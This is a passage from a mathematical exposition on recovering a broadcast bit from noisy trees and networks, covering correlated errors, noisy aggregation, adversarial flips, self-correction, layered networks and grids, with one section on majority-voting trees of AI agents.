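The λ = 0 channel shows why high-degree formulas are necessary. A single line of descent carries no information beyond one step, so an inner node's value can affect the evidence about the root only if descendants of at least two of its children contribute. The number of leaves required therefore doubles with each level. In the three-value example at depth n, any formula whose terms each involve fewer than 2^{n−1} leaves has zero correlation with the root. At depth 10, each useful term must involve at least 512 leaves.

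*Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials* (Koehler and Mossel, 2021) proves a result of this kind for channels with λ = 0. It also shows that kernel ridge regression, a standard machine-learning method, needs a huge number of examples to learn anything useful about the root in these cases. With the usual Gaussian kernel, that number grows exponentially in a power of N.

Broadcasting can have a fast algorithm even when formulas with degree somewhat above log N fail. Huang and Mossel therefore present it as a counterexample to the usual interpretation in many statistical problems, where researchers treat such a failure as evidence that no fast algorithm exists. Belief propagation and the simple rule for the three-value channel are both fast, but each applies a short calculation many times in succession, which produces a formula of very high degree.

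They suggest that recovery below the threshold instead requires depth, meaning many successive steps of calculation. Belief propagation resembles a neural network with one layer for each level of the tree. If each layer applies polynomials of bounded degree, a network with too few layers has too low a total degree to succeed. The theorem doesn't cover the functions that neural networks more commonly use. It also doesn't give a value for c, so we can't use it to calculate the degree a particular finite tree requires.

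Research on circuits provides some further evidence for this interpretation. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* constructs a channel with 16 values, below the threshold, for which an accurate guess is possible, but doing better than chance is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. This class roughly contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input size. The result applies only to this specially built channel.

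Real computational hardness may appear when the tree is not given. In community detection with five or more groups, physicists conjectured that in some cases below the threshold, one can find the groups but not efficiently.

### Losses that the observer can see

Now suppose each edge is an erasure channel, which copies the message correctly with probability p and otherwise marks it as missing. Every message below a missing one is then missing too.

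A single surviving leaf is now enough, because every message that arrives is correct. The chance that at least one leaf receives the message follows the earlier formula for unbroken lines of copies, with p in place of θ. On a tree with at least two children per node, the root's message reaches the leaves at any depth with lasting probability exactly when

bp > 1.

If losses are silent instead, a coin toss replaces each lost bit and the observer can't tell. The edge fidelity is then θ = p, so recovery requires bp² > 1.

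| Branching factor b | Largest tolerable loss per edge, if visible | Largest tolerable loss per edge, if silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 55% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |

Recovery is possible for any loss below these values. If only one copy in ten gets through, a node needs more than 10 children when losses are visible and more than 100 when they are silent.

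Accuracy can be much higher when losses are visible than when they are silent. With b = 3 and half of all copies lost, the message reaches the leaves of a very deep tree 76% of the time. If the losses are visible, an observer who tosses a coin when no message arrives is right 88% of the time. If they are silent, the success rate falls to 50%. When 20% of copies are lost, the success rate is 99.6% with visible losses and between 94% and 96% with silent ones.

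Visible and silent errors can also occur together. If a message arrives with probability p, and an arriving bit has flipped with probability ε, the nodes that received something form a random tree with bp children per node on average. The condition for recovery is then

bpθ² > 1.

For example, b = 3 and ε = 0.25 give bθ² = 0.75, so recovery fails. Suppose a check catches half of the wrong bits and marks them as missing. Each message then arrives with probability 0.875, and one in seven of those that arrive is wrong. This raises bpθ² to 1.34, so recovery becomes possible even though the check corrects no bits.

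### Large alphabets and grouped children

When the alphabet is large, silent changes are almost visible, because the random value that replaces the original will probably match nothing else nearby. This explains why the threshold for large alphabets, bλ = 1, has the same form as the one for erasures.

Lee let the number of values, q, and the depth of the tree grow together. Whenever bλ > 1, an observer with noisy readings of the leaves does as well in the limit as one with perfect readings, provided the tree is deep enough and the reading errors scatter widely over the wrong values. The chance of reading a given leaf correctly can shrink to zero. With b = 3 and λ = 0.5, it can shrink as fast as q^{−0.36}, which is about 0.7% for a million values. This is consistent with Janson and Mossel's theorem, which keeps the number of values fixed while the noise increases.

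Patterns can also appear among plain bits if children err in groups. In the hypertrees that Gu studied, each node has a random number of groups of children, d on average, with r − 1 children in each group. For positive λ, all the children in a group copy their parent's bit together with probability λ, and otherwise each tosses its own coin. The Kesten–Stigum condition treats the children as if they were separate:

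d(r − 1)λ² > 1.

Gu proved that this threshold is exact for groups of two or three children. It is also exact for groups of four when λ ≥ −1/18 (previously 1/7) and for groups of five when λ ≥ 1/46 (previously 11/75). For groups of six or more, earlier work showed that recovery is possible below the threshold when λ is close to zero, but not when λ is at least 1/5.

Group size matters because a large group is unlikely to agree by chance. Two coin tosses match half the time, but six all match only one time in 32. A unanimous group of six is therefore a sign of copying, as are two siblings that share a rare value.

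In the proof, Gu first showed that evidence below a certain strength always dies out under the threshold. Where this was not enough, Gu used a computer calculation with guaranteed error bounds to track the evidence from perfectly read leaves until it fell below that strength. Gu suggests that a similar method might settle the open cases with three or four values and few children per node. However, one of the method's main tools for comparing channels works less well for more than two values, and it is unclear how much computing power the calculation would need.

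## Allowing for unreliable aggregators and shared errors

So far, noise has flipped bits only on the way down the tree, independently on each edge, and the decoder has combined the leaves without error. In a real hierarchy, the people or programs that combine reports also make mistakes, and children given the same badly worded message may all misread it in the same way.

### Noise on the way up

Suppose that every one-bit message in recursive majority flips with probability δ as it travels up an edge, so that its upward fidelity is γ = 1 − 2δ. If a child's estimate has correlation u with the child's own bit, the message that arrives has correlation θγu with the parent's bit. Each level therefore replaces u with f_b(θγu), where f_b is the majority map from the noiseless case. Only the product θγ matters, and the condition for a lasting advantage becomes

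θγ · f_b′(0) > 1.

With three children per node, θγ has to exceed 2/3. If ε = 0.1 on the way down, γ must be above 0.833, so an upward message may flip at most 8.3% of the time.

| Branching factor b | Upward flips tolerated if ε = 0 | Upward flips tolerated if ε = 0.1 | Flips tolerated if equal in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.135 |
| 9 | 0.297 | 0.246 | 0.181 |

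Another rule for combining one-bit messages might do better than majority, but no rule works if bθ²γ² < 1. This follows from Evans and Schulman's inequality for noisy circuits, which bounds the information one point carries about another by the sum of the squared fidelities of all the paths between them. Here bⁿ paths lead from the root down to a leaf and back up to the top of the decoder, and each crosses n downward and n upward edges. The final output therefore carries at most (bθ²γ²)ⁿ bits about the root, which under that condition shrinks to zero as n grows. With three children and equal noise in both directions, recovery is impossible at flip probabilities above 0.120, while majority tolerates up to 0.092.

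Misreading the leaves once does much less harm than noise on the way up. Yu and Polyanskiy showed that symmetric noise on the leaves alone doesn't change the limiting success rate of the best decoder. Upward noise acts at every level, so a leaf's evidence has to cross n more noisy links before it reaches the top.

### Circuits built from unreliable gates

Von Neumann worked through the same arithmetic in 1952, when he asked whether a computer made of unreliable parts could compute reliably. In his model, each gate computes a function of k input bits and gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the other gates. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, describe this as the reverse of broadcasting, because von Neumann applies noisy gates to perfect copies of a bit, while broadcasting applies perfect gates to noisy copies.

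Von Neumann's remedy was to carry out each computation three times and feed the results into three-input majority gates. He showed that this works for ε below 0.0073, and noticed that it cannot work for ε at 1/6 or above, because a majority gate's output is then less reliable than its inputs. Recursive majority on a tree with three children per node fails at the same value, because moving the noise from the edges to the gates only swaps the order of multiplying by θ and taking a majority.

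In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to every odd number of inputs. The limit is

β_k = (1 − 1/f_k′(0))/2,

which again equals the critical noise for recursive majority with k children. Mossel points out that both results rest on the same recursion.

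The impossibility half of the proof bounds how well a formula can preserve one bit. If a function depends on many variables, at least one of them must pass through many gates on its way to the output. Fixing all the others leaves a formula that only has to preserve that variable. Evans and Schulman describe each intermediate result by its two error probabilities, one for each value of the variable, and plot them as a point in a square. When ε is at or above β_k, each gate confines these points to a smaller region around the useless outputs, whatever function the gate computes, and the region shrinks at the rate that majority gates would achieve. At ε = 0.2, for example, every formula of three-input gates for a function that depends on ten or more variables is wrong at least 30% of the time on some input.

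The bounds are weaker for circuits that can reuse intermediate results. Pippenger proved in 1988 that formulas fail once ε reaches (1 − 1/k)/2, and Feder extended this to all circuits. Evans and Schulman later lowered the value to (1 − 1/√k)/2. In terms of θ, these conditions are kθ ≤ 1 and kθ² ≤ 1, which are also the weak and strong conditions for ruling out recovery on a tree. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) compares the general bound of about 0.21 for three inputs with the 1/6 at which majority gates fail. These results leave open whether a better circuit works at noise levels between those two values.

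Majority voting isn't useful with only two inputs, but two-input gates can still compute reliably. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (1998), Evans and Pippenger proved that formulas of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1, can do so when ε is below about 0.0886. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) shows that no other choice of two-input gates tolerates more noise.

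### Errors that siblings share

Suppose again that the decoder is perfect, but that siblings can make mistakes together. With probability ρ, a node's b children share a single draw, so they either all copy correctly or all flip. Otherwise each child draws separately. Children of different parents draw independently. Every edge still flips with probability ε, and the correlation between two siblings' errors is ρ. From here on, ρ has this meaning, and R_n² is the squared correlation between the leaf count and the root's bit.

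The earlier second-moment calculation needs only one change. The average total is still (bθ)ⁿ, because correlations don't affect averages. The product of two siblings' multipliers now averages

κ = θ² + ρ(1 − θ²)

instead of θ². Two leaves that split at depth j descend from two siblings at depth j + 1, and below that level their paths run through different families. So every pair of distinct leaves picks up exactly one factor of κ/θ², wherever it splits. The ratio of the second moment to the squared average becomes

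1/R_n² = (bθ²)^{−n} + (1 − 1/b)(κ/θ²) Σ_{j=0}^{n−1} (bθ²)^{−j}.

We can check the formula on a tree of depth 1 with b = 3, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. Here κ = 0.82, so the second moment is 3 + 6 × 0.82 = 7.92. The squared average is 2.4² = 5.76, so the ratio is 7.92 / 5.76 = 1.375, which matches the formula.

The sum is the same as before, so it still converges exactly when bθ² > 1. Sibling correlation leaves the leaf count's threshold where it was and lowers the limit to

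R² = (bθ² − 1)/((b − 1)(θ² + ρ(1 − θ²))).

For b = 3 and ε = 0.1, R² falls from 0.72 with independent errors to 0.56 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.46 at ρ = 1. The guaranteed success rate of the best guess, (1 + R²)/2, falls from 86% to 78% and 73%.

The vote still works even at ρ = 1, when siblings always err together. A node's children then all hold the same bit, so we can treat them as one node. But each child has its own family of children, and different families err independently. The result is an ordinary tree one level shallower, with a single extra edge above its root and b copies of each leaf.

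The threshold for counting can differ from the threshold for recovery when siblings' errors are dependent. Suppose that at most one of a node's three children errs, and that each child is equally likely to err. The majority of every family is then always right, so recursive majority recovers the root with certainty at any depth. This works for ε up to 1/3, whereas the leaf count fails at ε = 0.25, where bθ² is 0.75. Errors that never coincide among siblings are therefore much less harmful than independent ones, provided the decoder compares siblings.

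Positively correlated errors can also leave usable patterns. In Gu's model, the errors of two siblings in the same group have correlation ρ = λ/(1 + λ), or one third at λ = 0.5. Recovery is still always possible above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, according to *Community detection in the hypergraph stochastic block model and reconstruction on hypertrees* (2024), so the correlation doesn't raise the recovery threshold here either. Large groups can even lower it, as Gu and Polyanskiy found in *Weak Recovery Threshold for the Hypergraph Stochastic Block Model* (2023).

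### Errors that a whole level shares

The outcome is quite different if errors spread across a level. Suppose that with probability ρ, all the nodes on a level make a single draw, and that different levels are independent. Two leaves that split at depth j now have correlated multipliers on every level below the split, so their product averages κ^{n−j}. The ratio becomes

1/R_n² = (bθ²)^{−n} + (1 − 1/b)(κ/θ²)ⁿ Σ_{j=0}^{n−1} (bκ)^{−j}.

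For any positive ρ, κ is larger than θ², so (κ/θ²)ⁿ grows without limit and the leaf count fails in deep trees however many children each node has. At ρ = 1 all the leaves agree, so together they give no more information about the root than a single leaf at the end of a chain, whose correlation with the root is θⁿ.

These are the values of R_n² for b = 3 and ε = 0.1.

| Errors | Depth 3 | Depth 10 | Limit |
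|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shared by siblings, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shared by siblings, ρ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Shared by the whole level, ρ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Shared by the whole level, ρ = 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 |

No cleverer decoder can repair this. With probability ρε, an entire level flips at once, and nothing in the leaves distinguishes that event from a different root bit. Even an observer who knew every other flip in the tree would be right with probability at most

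(1 + (1 − 2ρε)ⁿ)/2.

At ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this ceiling is 86% at depth 3, 67% at depth 10 and 52% at depth 30. Rare level-wide errors may be tolerable on a shallow tree. If a whole level flips only 1% of the time, the ceiling at depth 3 is 97%, though adding children does not raise it.

### Agents that vote in a tree

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models AI agents with both noisy aggregation and shared errors. Each leaf agent votes directly on a yes-or-no question instead of receiving a bit passed down the tree. Its vote has correlation μ₀ with the truth, so it is right with probability (1 + μ₀)/2. Every aggregator takes the majority of b votes and passes the result up. Messages arrive with fidelity γ, which increases with their length. But an agent's context window limits how much text it can read at once, so longer messages mean fewer children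 per aggregator.

Liu and colleagues assume that with probability ρ, all b votes that reach an aggregator are identical. The majority then just repeats the common vote. Otherwise the votes are independent. If the votes at one level have correlation μ with the truth, those at the next level have correlation

ργμ + (1 − ρ) f_b(γμ).

When μ is small, each level multiplies it by approximately

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ) f_b′(0)).

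They prove that this gain determines what happens in a deep tree. If α ≤ 1, the accuracy sinks to 50%, even if every leaf starts out right. If α > 1, the accuracy approaches the same stable value from any starting point better than chance, and that value is below 100% unless the messages are perfect. The proof extends the earlier argument for recursive majority. Because the map from one level to the next bends downwards, the ratio of output to input is greatest for very weak signals, where it equals α. If α exceeds 1, weak signals grow and strong ones shrink, both approaching the single value where the ratio is 1.

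For b = 5, the slope f_5′(0) is 1.875, so with ρ = 0.5, α = γ(0.5 + 0.5 × 1.875) = 1.4375γ. For α to exceed 1, the fidelity γ must exceed about 0.70, so at most 15% of messages may flip, compared with 23% when votes are independent. At γ = 0.8 both trees are above the threshold, but the stable accuracy is 86% with ρ = 0.5 and 99% with independent votes.

Liu and colleagues simulated trees with b = 5, γ = 0.6 and leaves that were right 52.5% of the time. They varied ρ from 0 to 0.8 and ran 50,000 trials per setting. The formula puts the threshold at ρ ≈ 0.24. It predicts an eventual accuracy of 85% when votes are independent and 50% when ρ is above the threshold. The simulated accuracy followed these predictions closely, with a sharper transition at 30 levels than at 10. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that real agents behave this way, because the simulated votes came from the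 same mathematical model as the formula.

A tree with a gain above 1 can still be a poor use of computation. With N leaves, a weak signal grows like N^s, where s = log α/log b, and Liu and colleagues prove that s never exceeds ½. For b = 5, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, s is 0.087, so ten times as many leaves strengthen a weak signal by only 22%. If a single agent gains more than that from ten times as much computation, it is better to put a large amount of computation into one agent. They also note that an aggregator able to read every leaf would do at least as well as any tree, so the only reason to add layers in their model is that the context window is too small.

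Using the same ρ on every level probably overstates the accuracy of deep trees. Liu and colleagues also study agents that report scores, which the aggregators average. When all the leaves report to one aggregator and every pair of leaf errors has correlation ρ, the mean squared error cannot fall below ρ times that of a single leaf. In their formula for a tree with perfect messages, the error falls to zero. But averaging in stages gives the same number as averaging all at once, so the same leaves cannot produce both results. The tree formula implicitly assumes that leaves in different branches share less error than siblings do. Agents built on the same model probably share some errors across the whole tree, and averaging cannot remove those errors however the aggregators are arranged.

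Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ and γ can vary with depth, prompts and task difficulty. They offer the model for finding the main bottleneck rather than predicting exact accuracy. They find the same bottlenecks in a large experimental comparison of agent systems by Kim and colleagues (2025), but the agreement is only qualitative.

### Sharing a flip and copying a vote

Correlation moves the threshold in Liu and colleagues' model but not in the sibling calculation. Siblings in the broadcast share a flip on the edges just above them, but the leaves below each sibling still provide separate evidence about its bit. In Liu and colleagues' model, siblings share the whole vote, so with probability ρ everything below b − 1 of the children contributes nothing.

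The difference does not come from using majorities instead of counts. If siblings share only their downward flips, recursive majority with perfect upward messages replaces u with

ρθf_b(u) + (1 − ρ)f_b(θu).

The slope of this map at zero is θf_b′(0) for every ρ, so its threshold doesn't move either.

Conversely, copying hurts the leaf count. Suppose that with probability ρ, the subtrees below a node's children are exact copies of one another, bits and all. A copied family multiplies the ratio 1/R_n² by 1/θ², whereas an independent family multiplies it by 1/(bθ²) and adds a constant. The ratio therefore stays bounded only if

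bθ² > 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

In effect, b children count as b/(1 + (b − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.5, five children count as 1.67, and the effective number never exceeds two, however many children there are.

So a single measured correlation between siblings' final answers isn't enough to judge a tree. The damage is limited if the answers agree because all the siblings misread the same instruction, but extra branches are mostly redundant if the siblings would give the same wrong answer whatever their subtrees reported.

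### Deliberate tampering

An adversary can coordinate errors in the most damaging way. With b = 3 and ε = 0.1, right leaves outnumber wrong ones at depth 20 by only about 1.2% of the total, so flipping about 0.6% of the leaves is enough to tie an average vote. Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, prove that, at least when θ is below some fixed value, an adversary who sees all the leaves and picks which ones to flip can hide the root from every decoder by flipping a share of the leaves that shrinks exponentially with depth.

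The adversary is powerful mainly because it can choose which leaves to flip. Hopkins and Li also consider a weaker adversary that sees every leaf before acting but can flip only leaves in a random subset. Against this adversary, ordinary belief propagation still gives nearly the right probability for the root in deep trees, provided the subset's share of the leaves is below a constant multiple of θ and bθ² exceeds a constant multiple of log(b/(1 − θ)). If the share is much larger than θ, recovery is impossible, because the adversary can cancel the small surplus of siblings that agree with their parent. Hopkins and Li leave open whether recovery under this attack is possible down to bθ² = 1, as it is when the flips are purely random.

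Even changes that look helpful can make recovery harder. In *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, Moitra, Perry and Wein let an adversary cut any edge whose ends hold different bits. Each cut removes a wrong copy and everything below it, and the observer doesn't see what is missing. They prove that for every average branching factor above 1, there is a noise level at which recovery is possible without the cuts and impossible with them.

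Their adversary cuts out nodes with one child where the bit flips on the way in and flips back on the way out. Each cut removes an error, but also a grandchild that held the right bit. For noise up to ε = 1/3, this lowers the fidelity across the two steps from (1 − 2ε)² to (1 − 3ε)/(1 + ε) among the remaining nodes. At ε = 0.2, it falls from 0.36 to 0.33. The tree also has fewer branches, and close to the threshold these small losses are enough to prevent recovery.

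The leaf count fails against a cutting adversary at every noise level above zero, because the adversary can cut leaves that match the root but not their own parent. These leaves make up a constant fraction of the row, far more than the surplus the vote depends on. Recursive majority does better, even when the adversary controls everything below each flipped edge, but it fails abruptly. With three children per node, it is right at least 84% of the time at its critical value of ε = 1/9. Just above that value, the adversary can make it wrong almost every time in a deep tree, whereas under random noise its accuracy declines smoothly to 50%.

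## Changing the network when the noise is too high

If a tree does not satisfy bθ² > 1, its designer can repeat messages, add children, remove levels, or let nodes compare what they received before passing it on. These changes differ in the resources they need, and only some of them make a single leaf more accurate.

The running example is a tree with three levels, b = 3 and ε = 0.25, so bθ² = 0.75. A single leaf agrees with the root 56% of the time, and recursive majority over all 27 leaves is right 68% of the time.

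### Repeating each message

Suppose each parent sends its bit m times and the child keeps the majority value. With three copies, the child gets the wrong bit if at least two of them flip, so the new flip probability is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 0.141 + 0.016 = 0.156.

With five copies, the flip probability is 0.104. The edge fidelity θ rises from 0.5 to 0.69 with three copies and 0.79 with five, which raises bθ² to 1.42 and 1.89. Individual leaves also become more accurate, because every edge on the path from the root is less noisy. At depth 3, a leaf agrees with the root 66% of the time with three copies and 75% with five. The number of nodes stays the same, but the tree carries three or five times as many messages.

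Repetition works best when the noise is already low. Three copies reduce a flip probability of 1% to about 0.03%. But at ε = 0.4, a tree with three children per node needs 17 copies of every message to pass the test.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that the copies on an edge share one draw with probability ρ, like the siblings in the earlier model. If ε_m is the flip probability with m independent copies, the actual flip probability is

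ρε + (1 − ρ)ε_m,

which never falls below ρε, however many copies the parent sends. At ρ = 0.5, three copies raise bθ² only to 1.06, and once ρ exceeds about 0.59 they no longer get the tree past the threshold. Repetition therefore helps against random slips in transmission, but probably not much against an ambiguous sentence that the child would misread every time.

### Adding children and removing levels

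Adding children raises bθ² proportionally, but the lowest θ that allows recovery falls only as 1/√b. At ε = 0.25, four children per node put the tree exactly at the threshold, where recovery still fails, so each node needs at least five.

For a fixed number of messages per node, adding children raises bθ² more than repeating messages does. Tripling the number of children triples b, while sending each message three times multiplies θ² by at most 2.25. With five times as many children or five copies, the factors are 5 and at most 3.52. But the extra children multiply at every level, so going from three children per node to nine increases the number of leaves at depth 3 from 27 to 729, and each leaf still matches the root only 56% of the time.

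Removing levels is much more effective. If the root sends its bit directly to 27 children with the same ε, each child is right 75% of the time and a majority vote is right 99.8% of the time.

| Design (ε = 0.25 per message) | bθ² | One leaf agrees with the root | Recursive majority is right | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, 3 children per node | 0.75 | 56% | 68% | 39 |
| The same, each message sent 3 times | 1.42 | 66% | 87% | 117 |
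| The same, each message sent 5 times | 1.89 | 75% | 95% | 195 |
| Three levels, 9 children per node | 2.25 | 56% | 92% | 819 |
| One level, 27 children | 6.75 | 75% | 99.8% | 27 |

The flat design is the most accurate and also sends the fewest messages. The rough signal-to-noise ratio is bⁿθ²ⁿ for n levels with b children per node, and bⁿθ² for a single level with the same number of leaves. For this tree, the single level's ratio is 16 times larger.

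The comparison is fair only if ε stays the same, and a node with 27 children may well write worse messages than a node with three. But the flip probability in the flat design would have to rise to 0.4375 before each of its leaves was as inaccurate as a leaf of the three-level tree. Even then, the 27 leaves together would hold at least as much information about the root as the tree's leaves do, because their errors would be independent. This follows from the comparison with separate chains that Evans and colleagues proved.

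So the main reason to keep the levels is a limit on how many children one node can handle. Where that limit applies, the designer can still shorten the message's path by letting every node read the root's original message, as when AI agents pass instructions by reference. If each reading fails independently with probability ε, each leaf is right with probability 1 − ε at any depth.

### Correcting errors on the way down

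In the broadcasts described so far, the observer combines evidence only after the bits reach the leaves. Gandolfi and Guenzani (2018), in *Self-Correction of Transmission on Regular Trees*, studied trees that also correct errors during the broadcast. Every k generations, the descendants k levels below each node all switch to the value most of them hold. The broadcast then continues from the corrected bits, and the observer takes a majority vote of the leaves.

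They show that the corrected tree behaves like an ordinary tree in which each corrected group is a single node. Let φ be the correlation between a node and the majority of its bᵏ descendants k levels down. The leaves' majority then keeps a lasting advantage when

bᵏφ² > 1.

With b = 3 and correction at every generation, the fidelity is φ = (3θ − θ³)/2, the same as if the parent sent each child the message three times. Here the parent sends each child only one copy, and the siblings compare their copies.

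| Correction, with b = 3 | Critical flip probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.211 |
| Every generation | 0.296 |
| Every second generation | 0.303 |
| Limit as corrections become rarer | 0.333 |

Gandolfi and Guenzani proved that correction raises the critical value for every b and k except b = 2 with k = 1, where a majority of two children is no better than a single child.

A tree corrected rarely tolerates more noise than one corrected often. Between the old threshold and the new limit, the majority's correlation with the ancestor, φ, shrinks roughly like (√b θ)ᵏ as k grows. Correction then copies that weak majority onto bᵏ nodes, whose later errors are independent. As a result, bᵏφ² is roughly proportional to (bθ)²ᵏ, which grows with k whenever bθ > 1. The limiting threshold for a self-correcting tree is therefore bθ = 1, the condition wrongly guessed for an ordinary tree.

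Correction at every generation also helps the shallow tree in the running example. Recursive majority on the corrected groups is right 77% of the time, while no decoder can exceed 75% without correction, by the squared-bias limit from the impossibility proof. Correction helps because the siblings remove errors before the next level inherits them, whereas a decoder at the leaves has to work with all the errors that have accumulated.

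The drawback of correction is that a group with a wrong majority becomes unanimously wrong. Gandolfi and Guenzani compare such groups to tumours. They also consider deleting the minority instead of converting it, which seems more biologically plausible. Deletion leaves at least half of each group, and the limiting threshold is the same as with conversion.

A more demanding scheme corrects fixed blocks of M nodes at every level, including nodes from different families. It works for any ε below ½ if M is large enough. All the nodes in a block hold the same bit, so the next block receives M independent copies of it, as it would with M repeats. At b = 3 and ε = 0.4, M has to be 17. Comparing nodes within a level takes resources in practice, and Gandolfi and Guenzani leave open which combination of block size and frequency is best for a given amount of resources.

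### Giving each node several parents

A tree has only one path from the root to each node. Makur and colleagues allow more than one in their random layered networks. Each node receives bits from d nodes chosen at random from the layer above, and each edge flips its bit independently with probability ε. The node then takes the majority of the bits it receives.

Let s be the share of nodes in a layer that match the root minus the share that don't. A randomly chosen parent's bit then has correlation s with the root's bit, and noise on the edge reduces this correlation to θs. If the layer is large, the next layer's s is close to f_d(θs), where f_d is the majority map from recursive majority, now applied down the network instead of up.

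The critical noise level is therefore the same as for recursive majority: 1/6 for three inputs, 0.233 for five and 0.271 for seven. Below this level, the map has two stable values, one positive and one negative, and s settles near the one matching the root. Above it, s shrinks to zero. With three inputs and ε = 0.1, about 94% of the nodes in each deep layer hold the root's bit, which matches the limiting success rate of recursive majority.

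A layer of finite size can still drift to the opposite stable value by chance, but the probability of this falls exponentially with the layer's size. Makur and colleagues prove that C log k nodes in layer k are sufficient if the constant C is large enough, because the failure probabilities then have a finite sum over infinitely many layers.

The layers must grow with depth. In the copy-or-redraw picture, the inputs to a layer of L nodes are all fresh coin tosses with probability (2ε)^{dL}, and when this happens the root's bit is lost for good. If each layer k has at most log k/(d log(1/2ε)) nodes, this probability is at least 1/k. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the loss eventually occurs. Logarithmic growth is still far slower than the exponential growth a tree needs.

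The most important difference from a tree is that, below the critical noise level, a single node stays correlated with the root no matter how deep its layer is. In a tree, a leaf at depth n has correlation θⁿ with the root, however many siblings it has, so the correlation shrinks towards zero as the depth grows.

| Three-way branching or three inputs, ε = 0.1 | Tree | Layered network with large layers |
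|---|---|---|
| One node at depth 20 agrees with the root | 50.6% | about 94% |
| One node, in the limit | 50% | about 94% |
| Layer size needed for recovery | exponential in depth | logarithmic in depth |

Cross-links are therefore useful when each node at the bottom has to act on its own copy of the message. At ε = 0.25, three or five inputs per node are not enough. A deep node is right about 80% of the time with seven inputs and about 90% with nine.

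For odd d, majority is the best rule for this purpose. Makur and colleagues use limits on noisy formulas, from the study of unreliable circuits, to show that at or above the critical noise level no choice of rules keeps a single deep node correlated with the root in a typical random network, as long as the layers grow without limit but not too fast. Some other rule might do better for an observer who reads a whole layer. If layers grow more slowly than exponentially, recovery is known to be impossible for every rule only when dθ² < 1, or ε > 0.211 for three inputs. Makur and colleagues conjecture that no rule beats majority when layers are logarithmic in size, but for three inputs the question is unresolved for ε between 0.167 and 0.211.

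When each gate has two inputs, alternating layers of AND and OR gates preserve the bit for ε below (3 − √7)/4, about 0.0886. Formulas of noisy NAND gates have the same limit.

### Choosing the links deliberately

The random construction shows that suitable networks exist but doesn't identify one. Makur and colleagues also give an explicit design based on expander graphs, sparse networks in which every small group of nodes links to many different nodes. If a few nodes in a layer are wrong, their links lead mostly to different nodes in the next layer, so few nodes there have several wrong parents. In most cases, the correct parents therefore outvote the wrong ones.

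For any noise level below one half, this design preserves the root's bit with logarithmic layers, provided each node has enough inputs. The proof's requirement on the number of inputs d includes the condition

8/d^{1/5} < ½,

which means more than 16⁵, or about a million, inputs per node. The corresponding layers would need hundreds of trillions of nodes. The theorem settles how layer size has to grow with depth, but its constants are no guide to building a real network. Random links with seven or nine inputs are far more practical at ε = 0.25.

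All of these results also assume independent errors. The earlier ceiling on accuracy under level-wide errors applies to any pattern of links.

### Why neighbouring links are not enough

Recovery depends on which nodes are linked, as well as how many. In a two-dimensional grid, layer k has k + 1 nodes, and each node receives bits from the two nodes just above it, or from one if it is on the boundary. These layers grow much faster than logarithmically. Yet Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018) conjectured in *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* that recovery from a grid is impossible at any noise level above zero, whatever shared rule the nodes use to combine bits.

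The intuition comes from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours' values. In a grid, wrong bits form long runs because neighbouring nodes share a parent. A node at the end of a run receives one bit from each side, and nothing in those two bits indicates which side is wrong. Choosing each node's parents at random from the whole previous layer avoids this problem.

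There are 16 possible rules for combining two bits. Two ignore both parents, and four depend on only one parent, which turns the grid into a tree that hardly branches. Recovery clearly fails for these six. Symmetry reduces the other ten to four: AND, XOR (whether the bits differ), NAND and logical implication.

In *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020) proved that recovery is impossible for AND and XOR at every ε between 0 and ½. For AND, they run two broadcasts with different root bits but the same random draws, and show that the two eventually agree on an entire layer. For XOR, every node's bit is a sum of the root's bit and earlier flips, so guessing the root amounts to decoding an error-correcting code, and standard results apply.

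NAND is harder, but the approach is again to run two broadcasts together and track the nodes where they may still differ. The differences die out if some weighted count of the patterns around these nodes never rises on average and is always at least a fixed multiple of the number of these nodes. Makur and colleagues found suitable weights numerically for several noise levels between 0.0001 and 0.2, which is strong evidence but not a proof for every ε.

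Bresler, Guo and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Linear Programs with Polynomial Coefficients and Applications to 1D Cellular Automata*, turned this search into a computer-assisted proof by letting the weights vary with ε. They showed that for every two-input rule, recovery is impossible when ε is positive but small enough, though they didn't establish how small. They also used a percolation bound to rule out recovery for all rules when ε is above about 0.105.

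The range in between appears to be still open for NAND and implication. Nobody has proved for grids that if recovery fails at low noise, it also fails at higher noise. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, 2025) constructs a one-dimensional automaton for which this is false. The automaton loses all trace of its starting state at low noise, retains some at slightly higher noise, and loses it again when noise is very high. *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (Marcovici and Taati, 2026) proves that a large class of noisy automata lose their starting state exponentially fast, but the class contains only automata with an equilibrium in which the cells are independent. Neither result settles the conjecture for grids.

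### Adding a third dimension

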